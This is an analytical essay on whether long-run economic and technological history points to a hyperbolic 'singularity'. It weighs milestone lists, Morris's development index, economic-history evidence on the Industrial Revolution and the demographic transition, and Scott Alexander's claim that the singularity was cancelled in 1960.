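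Leonid and Anton Grinin leave out biology and count only changes in technology over the last 40,000 years. They divide this period into four "production principles", roughly foraging, farming and crafts, industry, and a scientific-cybernetic era that is still under way. Each principle has phases, and the start of each phase counts as an event. A hyperbola fitted to these events accounts for 99 percent of the variation and becomes infinite in 2018. But the Grinins expect technology to speed up again between the 2030s and the 2070s, then slow down towards the end of the century. When they include the dates of these future phases, the singularity moves to about 2106. Because this later date partly restates their forecast, it can't be used as evidence for that forecast.

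### Do old events only look rare?

People know and care more about recent events, so a list of milestones may include fewer from earlier periods even if they were just as frequent then. Suppose people have made one important invention every century for the last 12,800 years, or 128 in all. The further back a historian looks, the fewer seem worth listing, and she ends up with those from 100, 200, 400, 800, 1,600, 3,200, 6,400 and 12,800 years ago.

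| Listed invention, years ago | Years to the next one on the list | Inventions she left out in between |
|---|---|---|
| 12,800 | 6,400 | 63 |
| 6,400 | 3,200 | 31 |
| 3,200 | 1,600 | 15 |
| 1,600 | 800 | 7 |
| 800 | 400 | 3 |
| 400 | 200 | 1 |
| 200 | 100 | 0 |

Every gap is half as long as the time since it began, so the points form a perfectly straight line on a log-log plot. The apparent rate is 2 divided by the number of years ago. This is almost exactly Korotayev's equation, except that the singularity falls in the year the historian makes her list. If she had made the list in 1800, the singularity would have fallen in 1800.

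The real lists look a lot like hers. In Modis's list, every gap between events but the last is between a third and three-quarters of the time from the earlier event to the year 2000. Perhaps history was that regular, or perhaps people who compile timelines like to include a few events on every timescale. Both lists have between two and three events for each tenfold step in time. That spacing alone would put the numerator in the equation between about 1.5 and 1.9, so it's not very surprising that the two equations are so similar.

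A fit of 99.9 percent is also easier to achieve than it seems. A gap can't be longer than the time since it began, so recent gaps have to be short, and gaps of a billion years can occur only near the start of the list. If Modis's dates had been scattered at random, with the same average number in each tenfold step back in time, a straight line would typically account for about 97 percent of the variation.

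Compilers also decide which events to merge into one milestone. Modis has a single milestone, dated to 430 million years ago, for the first vertebrates, land plants, trees, insects, amphibians and reptiles, although these took more than 200 million years to appear. Splitting it up would have made several much shorter gaps. It is also easier to give an event great weight when it is recent, as Panov did in 2005 when he weighted the collapse of the communist bloc equally with the extinction of the dinosaurs.

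Recency bias can't be the whole explanation. Some kinds of stone tool hardly changed for hundreds of thousands of years, and archaeologists are very unlikely to have missed an important invention in every century of that time. The gaps between major changes surely did shrink. But whether the trend is a hyperbola depends on how quickly they shrank, and a list can't show that unless its compiler applied the same standard to every period.

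A better test would use lists compiled in different centuries. If the trend is a real hyperbola, a list from 1900 should give roughly the same singularity date as one from 2000, whereas recency bias should put the date near the time each list was compiled. The dates from purely historical lists, from Grinchenko's 1981 to Modis's 2029, all fall within about thirty years of the list's compilation. Recency bias would produce this pattern, but so would a real hyperbola close to its end.

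### Is the singularity always near?

The journalist Kevin Drum agreed with Kurzweil about intelligent machines but thought the chart was a cheat because it stopped about thirty years before the book came out. In *The Singularity* (Washington Monthly, 2005), he extended the line to the previous month and found that major inventions should have been arriving about a week apart by then.

Kurzweil answered by email that nobody can validly extend a log-log plot, because its time axis never reaches the future. He meant the chart to show only that change accelerated in the past. He said forecasts should use an ordinary time axis and check that the trend won't run into limits. He is right about the future, but Drum extended the line only to the recent past, where it gives a definite prediction that turned out to be false. The extended line is also inconsistent with Kurzweil's own date for the singularity,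 2045. If the gaps between milestones were half the time left until then, they would still have been about twenty years long in 2005. Kurzweil based that date on trends in computing rather than on the chart, which doesn't support it.

The technology writer Kevin Kelly made a more general argument in *The Singularity Is Always Near*, published on The Technium. He called the singularity a mirage that moves along with us. On linear axes, an exponential curve seems to shoot upwards at whatever year the graph ends. Extending the graph by a few decades makes that steep part look flat and produces a new one at the end. Kelly imagined Benjamin Franklin drawing Kurzweil's chart in 1800 and concluding that the singularity was about to arrive.

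Kelly is right about exponential growth. If something doubles every twenty years, half its size always comes from the last twenty years, wherever the graph ends. But a hyperbola becomes infinite on a fixed date. When B is 1, the time left is 1 divided by the growth rate, so the growth rate is enough to work out the date. The table applies this formula to a hyperbola that becomes infinite in 2027 and, mistakenly, to steady growth of 0.5 percent a year.

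| Year of measurement | Growth on the hyperbola, percent a year | Date it implies | Date that steady 0.5 percent growth would imply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1027 | 0.1 | 2027 | 1227 |
| 1527 | 0.2 | 2027 | 1727 |
| 1827 | 0.5 | 2027 | 2027 |
| 1927 | 1.0 | 2027 | 2127 |

As Kelly says, the supposed singularity always stays 200 years away if growth is steady, but on the hyperbola its date is fixed at 2027. Franklin's chart would also have looked different from Kurzweil's. With 227 years left, even the most recent gaps between milestones would have been more than a century long, so the line would have flattened out towards 1800 instead of continuing straight to the present.

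Kelly and Kurzweil both describe the chart's straight line as exponential, which causes much of the confusion. An exponential curve would be straight only if the time axis were linear, and the chart's is logarithmic. Kelly's criticism of Kurzweil's chart still holds because, as he also points out, a straight line on an axis that counts years before the present always leads to an explosion at the present, whenever the chart is drawn.

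Kurzweil (2006) replied in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’* that he was comparing the singularity to the edge of a black hole, which is hard to see past, and had never meant a point of infinite growth. He agreed that an exponential curve looks the same everywhere, but argued that its effects don't. When the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet, doubled from 10,000 to 20,000 nodes, only a few thousand scientists cared. A decade later, the doubling from 10 to 20 million changed far more. This is a good reply, since a smooth curve can cross a threshold that matters. But the date of the singularity then depends on where the threshold is, which we can't work out from a list of past milestones.

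Kelly also thought people living through such a transition wouldn't notice it. He regarded language and writing as singularities of a sort, but believed that the people who acquired them experienced only gradual change. This view is close to the slow-singularity thesis, and it doesn't depend on his argument about graphs. When a reader objected that a singularity is a change in the rules, not in speed, Kelly admitted he had conflated the two ideas and said that a change in the rules could come any day.

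### Morris's index of social development

The historian and archaeologist Ian Morris avoids choosing milestones by scoring societies at regular intervals, which also lets him record declines that a list of firsts would miss. In *Social Development*, Morris (2010) scored the most developed parts of the "West" and the "East" from 14,000 BCE to 2000 CE. His West starts in southwest Asia, where farming began, and ends in the United States, while his East is China and later also Japan.

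The index has four components: energy use per person, including food and fuel; organisation, which he measures by the size of the largest city; the capacity to make war; and information technology. On each, the leading region in 2000 gets 250 points and every other score is in proportion. Americans used about 230,000 kilocalories per person per day in 2000, so one energy point equals 920 kilocalories. In total, the West scored 906 in 2000 and the East 565.

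On ordinary axes, both lines are almost flat until 1800 and then nearly vertical. On a logarithmic scale, Morris sees development rising for most of the time since the ice age, exponentially and "with the exponent increasing". He regards growth since 1800 as an extreme example of something that had been under way for thousands of years, which is the continuity claim. His scores for the East support this only in part:

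| Period | Eastern score at start and end | Growth, percent a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000–4000 BCE | 4.4 to 7.6 | 0.009 |
| 4000–2000 BCE | 7.6 to 12.1 | 0.023 |
| 2000 BCE–1 CE | 12.1 to 34.2 | 0.052 |
| 1–1800 | 34.2 to 49.8 | 0.021 |
| 1800–1900 | 49.8 to 71.1 | 0.36 |
| 1900–2000 | 71.1 to 564.8 | 2.1 |

The growth rate rises almost sixfold before the year 1, then falls by more than half and stays low on average for eighteen centuries. Morris describes a "hard ceiling" at just over 30,000 kilocalories per person per day, which blocked development around 100 CE and again around 1100. A ceiling that only industry could break fits a one-off transition better than hyperbolic growth. A defender of the thesis could reply that energy per person is the wrong measure in a Malthusian economy.

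The early scores are also rough. From 10,000 to 4000 BCE, the Eastern score rises by about 0.55 points, or 500 kilocalories, every thousand years, and such a steady rise looks assumed rather than measured. Morris thinks his errors are probably below 10 percent. He checked whether errors of 10 or 20 percent would change which region was ahead, but that check is little help in judging whether growth accelerated.

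Whether growth accelerated in the modern period depends on the scoring. The Western total rose 3.4-fold in the nineteenth century and 5.3-fold in the twentieth, which looks like further acceleration. But energy use per person rose about 2.4-fold in the nineteenth century and 2.5-fold in the twentieth, which is hardly any acceleration. The difference comes from war-making and information technology, which rose 50-fold and almost 80-fold in the twentieth century. Morris scores these against the weapons and computers of 2000, so all earlier armies and libraries score close to zero.

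Morris discussed what the historical record implies for the future in an interview with Rob Wiblin, *Ian Morris on whether deep history says we’re heading for an intelligence explosion*. Wiblin suggested that if growth rates tripled again, the world economy could become 22,000 times larger in a century. Morris wouldn't commit to such a number, but he thought history supported the premise that the growth rate has been rising. He also thought growth only appears to be slowing, because new technologies, especially machine intelligence, have yet to affect it.

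He doesn't use the curve to predict a date. He thinks the least likely future is one in which people stay much as they are but have better gadgets. He expects humanity either to turn into something very different or to go extinct, perhaps suddenly in a nuclear war, though he is optimistic about avoiding that. He also gives more weight to collapse than Kurzweil does in his chart. Earlier collapses, such as the one in the eastern Mediterranean around 1200 BCE, always spared some other regions. A collapse of today's global civilisation might leave nobody outside it to start the recovery.

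## What economic historians find before and during the Industrial Revolution

For a few countries, economic historians have better evidence than lists of milestones, going back seven or eight centuries. They have used medieval and early modern manorial accounts, customs records, tithe files and tax returns to reconstruct output and population, sometimes year by year. If growth accelerated over the whole farming era, these reconstructions should show it accelerating well before the first factories. If industrialisation was a one-off transition, they should show little trend until shortly before it, though there could be temporary bursts of growth.

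### Income per person since the Middle Ages

England and Holland have enough records for historians to add up output sector by sector. For Italy and Spain they use a shortcut. They estimate food consumption from wages, prices and the way people in poor countries spend their money today, then use the share of people living in towns to estimate the rest of the economy. Broadberry, Guan and Li (2017), in *China, Europe and the Great Divergence*, added China, using official surveys, local gazetteers and crop yields. They give income per person in 1990 dollars:

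| Year | England | Holland | Italy | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1300 | 755 | – | 1,482 | – |
| 1400 | 1,090 | 1,245 | 1,601 | 1,032 |
| 1500 | 1,114 | 1,483 | 1,403 | 858 |
| 1600 | 1,123 | 2,372 | 1,244 | 865 |
| 1700 | 1,563 | 2,403 | 1,350 | 1,103 |
| 1800 | 2,080 | 2,617 | 1,244 | 614 |

The English figures for 1700 and 1800 cover all of Great Britain. Bare subsistence is about $400. Average income was almost twice subsistence in England in 1300 and six times subsistence in Holland by 1600. The rich raise these averages, but the claim that incomes stayed near subsistence until 1800 still looks too simple.

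Rising income was rare, though. Italians were poorer in 1800 than in 1300, and the Chinese were poorer than in 1020, when their income was about $1,006. Broadberry and Zhai (2025), in *Innovation and the Great Divergence*, report that France, Sweden, Poland, Portugal and Germany also had no upward trend between 1300 and 1800. (Their newer figures for China have a gentler fall after 1700, of about 0.3 percent a year.)

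But the slow-singularity thesis is about total output. The next table gives Broadberry and Zhai's estimates for Britain. Productivity growth here means the output growth left after subtracting the contributions of labour, skills, capital and land.

| Period | Output, percent a year | Population, percent a year | Productivity, percent a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1340s–1400s | −0.73 | −1.28 | 0.25 |
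| 1400s–1450s | −0.21 | −0.14 | −0.35 |
| 1450s–1640s | 0.50 | 0.53 | −0.19 |
| 1640s–1690s | 0.84 | −0.05 | 0.49 |
| 1690s–1830s | 1.08 | 0.74 | 0.31 |
| 1830s–1860s | 2.28 | 1.16 | 0.36 |

From the 1450s onwards, output grew faster in each period than in the one before. In the 1830s, the British economy was about 18 times as large as in the 1450s and was growing about 4.6 times as fast. That corresponds to a B of about 0.53, almost exactly what Roodman found for the world.

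But in the 1450s Britain was still near its low point after the Black Death, which had killed more than half the population within a century. By the 1640s output was only about 50 percent higher than in the 1340s, having grown 0.13 percent a year, yet over the next fifty years it grew six times as fast. Measured from the 1340s, the same figures look like a sudden break in the 1640s. The 1340s are probably the fairer starting point, because after the plague people could grow more food without new ideas by reoccupying abandoned fields.

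Productivity follows a similar pattern. It fell slightly for two centuries, began to grow in the 1640s, and grew no faster in the age of railways than it had in the mid-to-late 1600s. Output accelerated because Britain had more people, more capital and more schooling. Better technology may have contributed to all three, so the productivity figures probably understate its role. Even so, they look more like a single rise in the growth rate than a gradual acceleration.

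China's economy was much larger than Britain's, so a feedback loop between people and ideas should have been stronger there if China had been isolated. Yet Chinese output grew by 0.78 percent a year between the 980s and the 1120s, 0.35 percent between the 1400s and the 1620s, and 0.40 percent between the 1690s and the 1840s. Kremer would reply that ideas cross borders, but if they spread that well, it's hard to see why Chinese productivity was falling while Britain's rose.

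### Bursts of growth that faded

Goldstone (2002) argues in *Efflorescences and economic growth in world history* that many premodern economies had "efflorescences", spurts in which population and towns grew while living standards and technology improved. His examples include medieval Europe, Holland in its Golden Age and Qing China. He objects to the idea that premodern economies grew slowly or not at all, interrupted only by periodic crises.

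Premodern Holland grew at an almost modern rate for eighty years without starting a modern acceleration. Broadberry and Zhai estimate that its output grew by 1.92 percent a year between the 1540s and the 1620s, enough to multiply it more than fourfold. Income per person grew by 0.87 percent a year, more than twice as fast as in Britain between the 1690s and the 1830s. Dutch fishermen gutted and salted herring at sea, shipbuilders designed roomier cargo ships, and engineers used windmills to control water levels on reclaimed land. Output then shrank slightly for forty years and hardly grew until the 1800s.

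Historians often cite Song China as another case. By the eleventh century, Chinese farmers were planting a quick-ripening rice and ironmasters were smelting with coke, which Europeans did on a large scale only in the eighteenth century. Between the 980s and the 1120s, population grew by 0.87 percent a year, more than ten times the world average for the years 1 to 1500. Output grew a little more slowly, so income per person fell slightly. Over the next 280 years, which included the Mongol conquest, both population and output shrank.

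Broadberry and Zhai estimate that productivity grew by 0.13 percent a year in this period, but the figure depends on their measure of skills, which is the number of book titles. They treat the total stock of skills as constant while the population more than tripled. If skills per person had stayed constant instead, productivity growth would have been about −0.04 percent a year. The case for a burst of technological progress under the Song therefore rests more on the inventions themselves than on estimates of productivity growth.

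Goldstone's example of Qing China fits the newer estimates badly. Income per person rose by 0.20 percent a year between the 1620s and the 1690s, largely because about a quarter of the population died during the change of dynasty, leaving more land for the survivors. From the 1690s to the 1840s, population grew by 0.70 percent a year while income and productivity fell.

By these estimates and Kremer's world totals, China accounted for roughly half of the world's population growth between 1690 and 1840. Kremer's model treats faster population growth as a sign of faster technical progress, but much of China's growth seems to have come from dividing the land into smaller plots. World population growth can therefore speed up for a century or more without a matching improvement in technology, which is also awkward for the thesis.

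Broadberry and Zhai, drawing on work by Broadberry and John Wallis, also find that Britain and the Netherlands pulled ahead by shrinking less, not by growing faster in good years. Suppose income grows by 3 percent in half of all years and falls by 3 percent in the other half, so average growth is zero. If growth in good years slows to 2.5 percent, but good years make up 60 percent of the total and losses in bad years drop to 2 percent, average growth rises to 0.7 percent. Something like this seems to have happened in northwest Europe, where average growth in good years was slowing.

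A society can gain in this way only until it has no bad years left, so this source of growth fits a transition better than an endless acceleration. It also suggests that protecting earlier gains, for example through stable government or better food markets, mattered as much as the rate of invention.

### English wages and the turning point before industry

In 2005 the economic historian Gregory Clark published a series of English building workers' wages from 1209 to 2004. Adjusted for prices, the wages had no trend before 1800. They were high after the Black Death, when workers were scarce, and fell as the population recovered.

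This seems to contradict estimates that income per person more than doubled between the 1400s and the 1830s. But days worked per person roughly tripled over the same period in the series that Broadberry and Zhai use. If that is right, people earned more per year but not per day, and much of the rise in income before industrialisation came from giving up leisure.

Clark also compared his wage series with population to date the end of technological stagnation. If technology is fixed, wages should fall as population grows, because more people are working the same land. If wages hold steady while population grows, workers must have become more productive. Clark put the end of stagnation at around 1640. Bouscasse's estimates, which rely on the same logic, put it at around 1600 and show productivity growth rising after 1800 to about 5 percent per decade.

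These dates agree fairly well with the break in Broadberry and Zhai's figures, though the studies share some of their data. They also come more than a century before James Watt's steam engine. Growth in England therefore began before the factories, but these studies don't find that it had been building up since the Middle Ages. Growth is perhaps best described as rising in two steps, one in the seventeenth century and one in the nineteenth.

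### Did better technology make people richer?

Kremer's loop requires better technology to raise population but not, in the long run, income per person. *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch* (Ashraf and Galor, 2011) tested this by comparing countries in the years 1, 1000 and 1500. Its model is Malthusian, like Kremer's, but also explains what sets the subsistence income. In it, parents spend a fixed share of income on children, so income per person always returns to the cost of raising a child divided by that share, whatever the technology.

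They had no direct measure of technology for 1500, so they used the time since people in each country took up farming. Countries that started earlier also had better transport and communications in the years 1 and 1000. For the 31 countries with income estimates for 1500, they found these effects:

| Difference between countries | Effect on population density | Effect on income per person |
|---|---|---|
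| 1 percent longer since farming began | +1.34 percent | +0.16 percent |
| 1 percent more productive land | +0.58 percent | +0.04 percent |

Only the effects on density are statistically distinguishable from zero. On these estimates, a country that had farmed for twice as long as another was about two and a half times as densely populated but only 12 percent richer.

Early farming and high population density might both have some other cause. To check this, Ashraf and Galor used the number of wild plants and animals suitable for domestication in each region to predict when farming began there. The estimated effect of earlier farming on density in 1500 became stronger, which supports their interpretation.

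The result for income is less certain. With so few countries in the data, the country in the example with the longer history of farming could have been anywhere from slightly poorer than the other to about a third richer. The incomes are Maddison's estimates, many of which he assumed to be close to subsistence. The population densities come from McEvedy and Jones, who sometimes guessed a population from the kind of economy a place had. Ashraf and Galor checked the income data in several ways, including giving less weight to countries with fewer observations, and still found only small effects. Their study is good evidence that gains mostly increased population, but it can't rule out a modest rise in income.

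Ashraf and Galor also found that the advantage of an early start shrank over time, which fits the thesis less well. In the version that uses wild plants and animals, 1 percent more farming time raised population density by 3.5 percent in the year 1, 2.9 percent in 1000 and 2.1 percent in 1500, though the sample of countries changed slightly. If each region had followed its own hyperbola, those with a head start would have pulled further ahead. Ashraf and Galor attribute the decline to diminishing returns to the advances that farming set off. Late starters may also have caught up by copying their neighbours, in which case growth could still have accelerated in the world as a whole.

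### How sudden was the Industrial Revolution?

Estimates of British growth during the Industrial Revolution have fallen substantially. In 1962 Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole estimated that income per person grew by about 1.6 percent a year between 1801 and 1831. In 1985 the economic historian Nick Crafts lowered the estimate to about 0.5 percent.

Much of the revision came from giving cotton less weight. Suppose cotton output grows by 8 percent a year and the rest of industry by 1 percent. Industry as a whole then grows by 2.4 percent if cotton makes up 20 percent of it, but by only 1.35 percent if cotton makes up 5 percent. Cotton was a tiny share of industry in the 1770s, so its very fast growth added little to the total until later.

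Slower growth also means that Britain was already richer in 1801. Historians know income in 1831 better than income in 1801, and cutting growth between those years from 1.6 to 0.5 percent a year raises the estimate for 1801 by nearly 40 percent. The revision therefore moves some growth from the classic period of industrialisation into the centuries before it, which supports continuity.

That support is limited, because a new way of producing things can be revolutionary while still too small to affect the average. Maxine Berg and Pat Hudson objected in 1992 that national totals hide how much changed in particular regions and trades. A few fast-growing industries in a slow-growing economy would make overall growth accelerate gradually even if they did not continue an older trend.

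### High wages and cheap coal

In *The British Industrial Revolution in Global Perspective* (2009), Robert Allen argued that British wages were unusually high and British coal unusually cheap, so it paid to invent machines that replaced labour with coal and capital. For example, a pump that burns £10 of coal and saves £15 in wages is a good investment, but it isn't worth building where the same coal costs £20 and the labour £6.

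Allen calculated that the annual return on the cost of a spinning jenny, an early machine that spun several threads at once, was 38 percent in England, 2.5 percent in France and negative in India. He argues that European trade had made London rich and raised its wages, and that the growing city's need for heating helped create the coal industry. Later improvements made the machines efficient enough to be profitable in low-wage countries too.

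Other historians dispute his wage figures. Judy Stephenson found in 2018 that building workers in London received 20 to 30 percent less than the standard series suggest, because the recorded rates were what contractors charged their customers. Jane Humphries and Benjamin Schneider found that hand spinners, whom the jenny replaced, earned very little.

If Allen is right, the Industrial Revolution was mostly a one-off transition, since it depended on an unusual combination of high wages and cheap coal in one country. The growth of trade that raised wages could have been part of a longer trend, unlike the presence of coal under Newcastle.

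E. A. Wrigley, who helped to reconstruct England's population history, makes an even stronger case for a break. He calls the economy before coal an organic economy, because nearly all its heat and power came from plants, either burned as fuel or eaten by people and working animals. Plants need land, so making more charcoal for blacksmiths meant growing more trees and leaving less room for grain and pasture. Growth gets harder as such an economy gets larger, which is the opposite of hyperbolic growth.

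Coal removed this limit because it is the stored growth of ancient forests. Wrigley calculated that by 1800 the coal burned in England and Wales supplied as much heat as woodland covering about a third of the country. By 1850, supplying the same heat as coal would have required woodland one and a half times the size of the country. Coal made the growth of the nineteenth century possible, but the switch from energy that grows each year to energy stored underground can happen only once.

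But coal can't easily explain the timing. The English had been burning more and more of it since the sixteenth century, and Clark and David Jacks argued in 2007 that coal output could have expanded at any time before 1760 if there had been enough demand. They also estimated that owning the coal reserves added almost nothing to British incomes. If they are right, Wrigley's limit didn't hold back growth in 1700, though it would have mattered a great deal later.

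### Useful knowledge

Joel Mokyr thinks the main change was in what people knew and how they shared it. Earlier inventors often discovered that something worked without learning why. In France around 1800, for example, Nicolas Appert worked out how to preserve food in sealed containers, but nobody yet understood the role of bacteria, so it was difficult to find out why some batches went bad. Mokyr argues that earlier bursts of invention faded because people soon run out of ways to improve a technique they don't understand.

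In the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries, European scholars and craftsmen increasingly exchanged what Mokyr calls useful knowledge, through letters, societies, encyclopaedias and personal contact. Craftsmen could now use scholars' theories to improve machines, and scholars could find new questions by studying those machines. Broadberry and Zhai offer some supporting evidence. The number of famous British scientists began to rise steeply in the early seventeenth century, faster than in China. Between 9 and 12 percent of English teenage boys started paid apprenticeships in the eighteenth century, so England had many skilled people who could put ideas into practice. Counts of famous scientists depend on whom later historians chose to remember, but the apprenticeship figures come from records made at the time.

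The economist Justin Yifu Lin used a similar distinction to explain why China lost its lead. He argued that invention once came mostly from farmers and craftsmen noticing things while they worked, which favoured a country with many of them. In his account, their numbers mattered less once inventors relied on experiments and science, and China's examination system and unified ideology discouraged the move to those methods.

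These accounts keep a feedback loop but change how it works. In the growth equation, Mokyr's useful knowledge would lower β, because each discovery makes the next one easier to find, and a lower β raises B. If Lin is right, Kremer's link between population and invention was probably real in the farming era and became weaker afterwards. Both accounts therefore favour a transition from one kind of growth to another. A defender of continuity would answer that a larger and better-connected population produced printing, universities and scientific societies. That is plausible, but it doesn't explain why the world's most populous country made less use of them.

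### Crops from the Americas

World population also grew faster after 1500 because crops from the Americas spread to Europe, Asia and Africa, a change that had little to do with science or steam. Maize, potatoes, sweet potatoes and cassava grew in places where older crops did badly. Their spread was part of the Columbian exchange, the movement of crops, animals and diseases across the Atlantic that began when Europeans reached the Americas. Old World diseases, along with conquest and forced labour, killed most of the people in the Americas.

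Nathan Nunn and Nancy Qian estimated in 2011 that the potato alone accounts for about a quarter of the Old World's population growth between 1700 and 1900. They compared places that were suitable for growing potatoes with places that weren't, before and after the crop arrived. If the same share applied to Kremer's world population totals, growth without the potato would have been about 0.40 percent a year instead of 0.49 percent, still several times faster than in the Middle Ages.

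The new crops probably mattered less in China than people often suppose. According to Broadberry and colleagues, maize and potatoes together covered less than 5 percent of Chinese farmland in 1850. That is only about a seventh of the land farmers had added since the 1690s. Over the same period, the population almost tripled.

A transfer of crops can happen only once, so it is a poor source of lasting acceleration. It could still have contributed to such acceleration, since the extra people it fed could have had new ideas. Kremer's model also predicts a gain when two isolated regions meet, but the gain from contact with the Americas would not come from extra inventors, because on his figures the Americas had about 3 percent as many people as the Old World. They contributed crops that farmers had bred over thousands of years.

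### Do so many causes need a common cause?

Some evidence supports each of high wages, coal, science, trade, new crops and fewer bad years as a cause of the Industrial Revolution. Most of these became important in northwest Europe within about three centuries, after more than ten thousand years of farming. That would be a remarkable coincidence if they were unrelated. If four independent changes were each equally likely to happen in any of forty 300-year periods, the chance of all four falling in the same period would be 1 in 64,000.

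A long feedback between people and ideas could be the missing common cause. More people meant more trade and larger cities, which supported the printers, shipbuilders and instrument makers who made science and ocean voyages possible. Goldstone (2015), in *Why and where did modern economic growth begin?*, says that an account of Britain between 1700 and 1900 must explain a sustained acceleration based on innovation in many areas, including energy, materials, transport and organisation. A single piece of luck such as coal wouldn't obviously improve all of these at once, which is the strongest argument economic history offers for continuity.

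But a chain of causes, of the kind Garfinkel had in mind, would also explain the timing. If trade raised wages, high wages encouraged machines, and machines created a demand for coal, one initial change could have set off the others. Historians also look for causes among the things that happened shortly before an event. If growth had taken off in Song China, they would now be writing about coke, rice and porcelain, and those would seem to have coincided just as neatly.

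The feedback between population and ideas explains roughly when industrialisation happened better than it explains where or how fast. Far more people were alive to have ideas in 1700 than in 5000 BCE, so a take-off was more to be expected in the later period. But the feedback does little to explain why the take-off came in Britain, which had under 2 percent of the world's people, or why world output then grew faster than Roodman's curve. A slow trend could have made an industrial revolution likely, while local conditions, including the property rights that Jones emphasised, determined its date and speed. The evidence fits this combination better than it fits either a smooth curve or a break with no earlier trend behind it.

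### A singularity that has already happened

Some writers accept that the Industrial Revolution was a singularity and conclude that the singularity is behind us. *The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone* lists things that futurists expect, and Shalizi argues that each has already happened. Technology grew too unpredictably for even geniuses to forecast, which is the horizon sense of the word. Human life changed in a massive and disorienting way, which is the rupture sense. He also finds science fiction's inhuman information-processing systems in markets and bureaucracies, which keep expanding and treat people as disposable.

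He doesn't use "singularity" in the mathematical sense, and his end date of 1918 would make little sense if he did, because world output grew more than twice as fast in the 1960s as in the decades before the First World War. The date fits the rupture in Europe and North America much better than it fits the world, since industrialisation had hardly begun for most people in Asia and Africa in 1918.

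DeLong deals with this problem by treating the change as unfinished. His Equitable Growth essay describes two stages. From 1750 to 1870 the British Industrial Revolution opened up new possibilities, and from 1870 to 2010 people settled the patterns that the rest of the world is likely to follow. When he reposted the essay, he called the years from 1776 to 1914 "the real singularity in human history" in a new introduction.

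DeLong uses "singularity" to mean a rupture. He says that before 1800 the economy changed little within a century, and a historian might need to look across five hundred years to see a change. Since then, machines have taken over most of the digging, spinning and carrying that people used to do, and in rich countries most people no longer work to produce necessities. Writing in 2013, he adds that at least a quarter of the world's people still lived much as their preindustrial ancestors had. On this view, the singularity can be over in the most advanced economies while it is still under way elsewhere.

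The science fiction writer Terry Bisson puts the peak later and the beginning much earlier. He describes an S-curve that began about five hundred years ago with printing and the European discovery of the Americas, rose slowly until the 1850s, and shot up around 1900. His example is his mother, who was born in a small Kentucky town an overnight steamboat trip from the nearest city. She lived to fly to his wedding in New York in three hours and take a phone call from Thailand.

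Bisson also uses "singularity" in the rupture sense, for a world that the girl who saw it begin could not have recognised. His S-curve allows for centuries of acceleration, as the slow-singularity thesis does, but not for a further explosion. He thinks the curve is already flattening, because a modern airliner is a refinement of earlier aircraft and the internet a refinement of the telephone and television. This describes many changes in daily life since the 1960s fairly well. But he also assumes that computers will only ever store and repeat what people tell them, an assumption that looks much less safe now than when he wrote.

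## Growth since 1960 and the question of renewed acceleration

World population grew by about 2 percent a year in the late 1960s and grows by a little over 0.8 percent a year now. If Kremer's fitted line still held, the 2026 population of 8.3 billion would be growing by more than 4 percent a year. Growth in world output has slowed less, from about 5 percent a year in the 1960s to 3.6 percent in the 2010s. The acceleration has stopped, whatever its earlier shape, and people now disagree about whether it could start again.

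### How the demographic transition cut the loop

The demographic transition usually begins when death rates fall. Suppose women have five children each, and three die before they have children of their own. Each couple leaves two adults, so the population stays the same size. If clean water, better food and vaccines save two of those three, each couple leaves four adults and the population doubles every generation. Later, couples choose to have about two children, nearly all of whom survive, and the population levels off at a much larger size.

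In a Malthusian economy, people with more food raised more children. That stopped being true in the richest countries in the late nineteenth century, and in most others during the twentieth. Economists have suggested several reasons: parents no longer need extra births to be sure some children survive, schooling makes each child more expensive, and women who can earn more give up more income by staying at home. If Galor and Weil are right that technological progress itself led parents to have fewer children, the feedback between people and ideas caused its own end.

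The average woman had about four children in the mid-1970s and has about 2.2 now, slightly more than a population needs to replace itself. The United Nations (2024) expects the world's population to rise from 8.2 billion in 2024 to about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, then fall to about 10.2 billion by 2100, which is 700 million fewer than it projected a decade earlier. *World Population Prospects 2024* (United Nations, 2024) puts the chance of a peak this century at 80 percent, up from about 30 percent ten years before. Newspapers such as the Austrian daily Kurier were still reporting the peak of 10.3 billion in July 2026 (*Weltbevölkerung*, 2026).

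A population that has stopped growing still has ideas, so it's not obvious that growth in output should suffer. The answer depends on Kremer's more general equation, in which technology A grows at the rate g × p^λ × A^(−β). Here p is the number of people looking for ideas, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Technology can grow at a steady rate only if extra researchers exactly offset the extra difficulty, which requires

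growth rate of A = (λ / β) × growth rate of p

If λ is 1 and β is 3, it takes 3 percent more researchers each year to keep technology growing by 1 percent a year. Before the demographic transition, better technology led to more people, so p could grow faster and faster. After the transition, p stopped responding to output, and technology can grow only as steadily as the number of researchers does. The same equation therefore produces accelerating growth before the transition and steady growth after it. Davidson prefers models like this to Roodman's equation for projecting growth, because they explain the twentieth century better and can explain earlier acceleration about as well.

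### Was the singularity cancelled in 1960?

In 2019 the blogger Scott Alexander popularised this explanation, arguing that the singularity was cancelled in 1960. He credited most of the good ideas in his argument to a conversation with Paul Christiano. His main graph plots the world economy's doubling time against the number of years before 2020, with both axes logarithmic. Doubling times fall along a nearly straight line towards the early twenty-first century until about 1960, when they stop falling.

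Alexander claimed that an economist in ancient Egypt, medieval Burgundy or Victorian England could have extrapolated the same trend and arrived at the same date, within a century or two. The table gives a rough check of this claim, using estimated growth rates to calculate the time left on a smooth hyperbola, 1 / (B × growth rate), from the middle of each period. It shows results for both Roodman's B and a B of 1. The first row uses Kremer's population growth rate, since output and population grew together in that period.

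| Period | Growth, percent a year | Date of infinity if B is 0.55 | Date of infinity if B is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4000–1000 BCE | 0.066 | about 250 CE | about 1000 BCE |
| 1–1000 | 0.04 | about 5000 | about 3000 |
| 1000–1500 | 0.17 | about 2320 | about 1840 |
| 1700–1820 | 0.52 | about 2110 | about 1950 |
| 1870–1913 | 2.1 | about 1980 | about 1940 |
| 1960–1970 | 5.0 | about 2000 | about 1985 |
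| 2010–2019 | 3.6 | about 2065 | about 2040 |

The Egyptian would have expected infinite output long before the Middle Ages, while someone extrapolating from growth in the first millennium would have expected it thousands of years after today. Fitting all the data before each forecast would reduce some of this variation, but the predicted date was clearly much less stable than Alexander thought.

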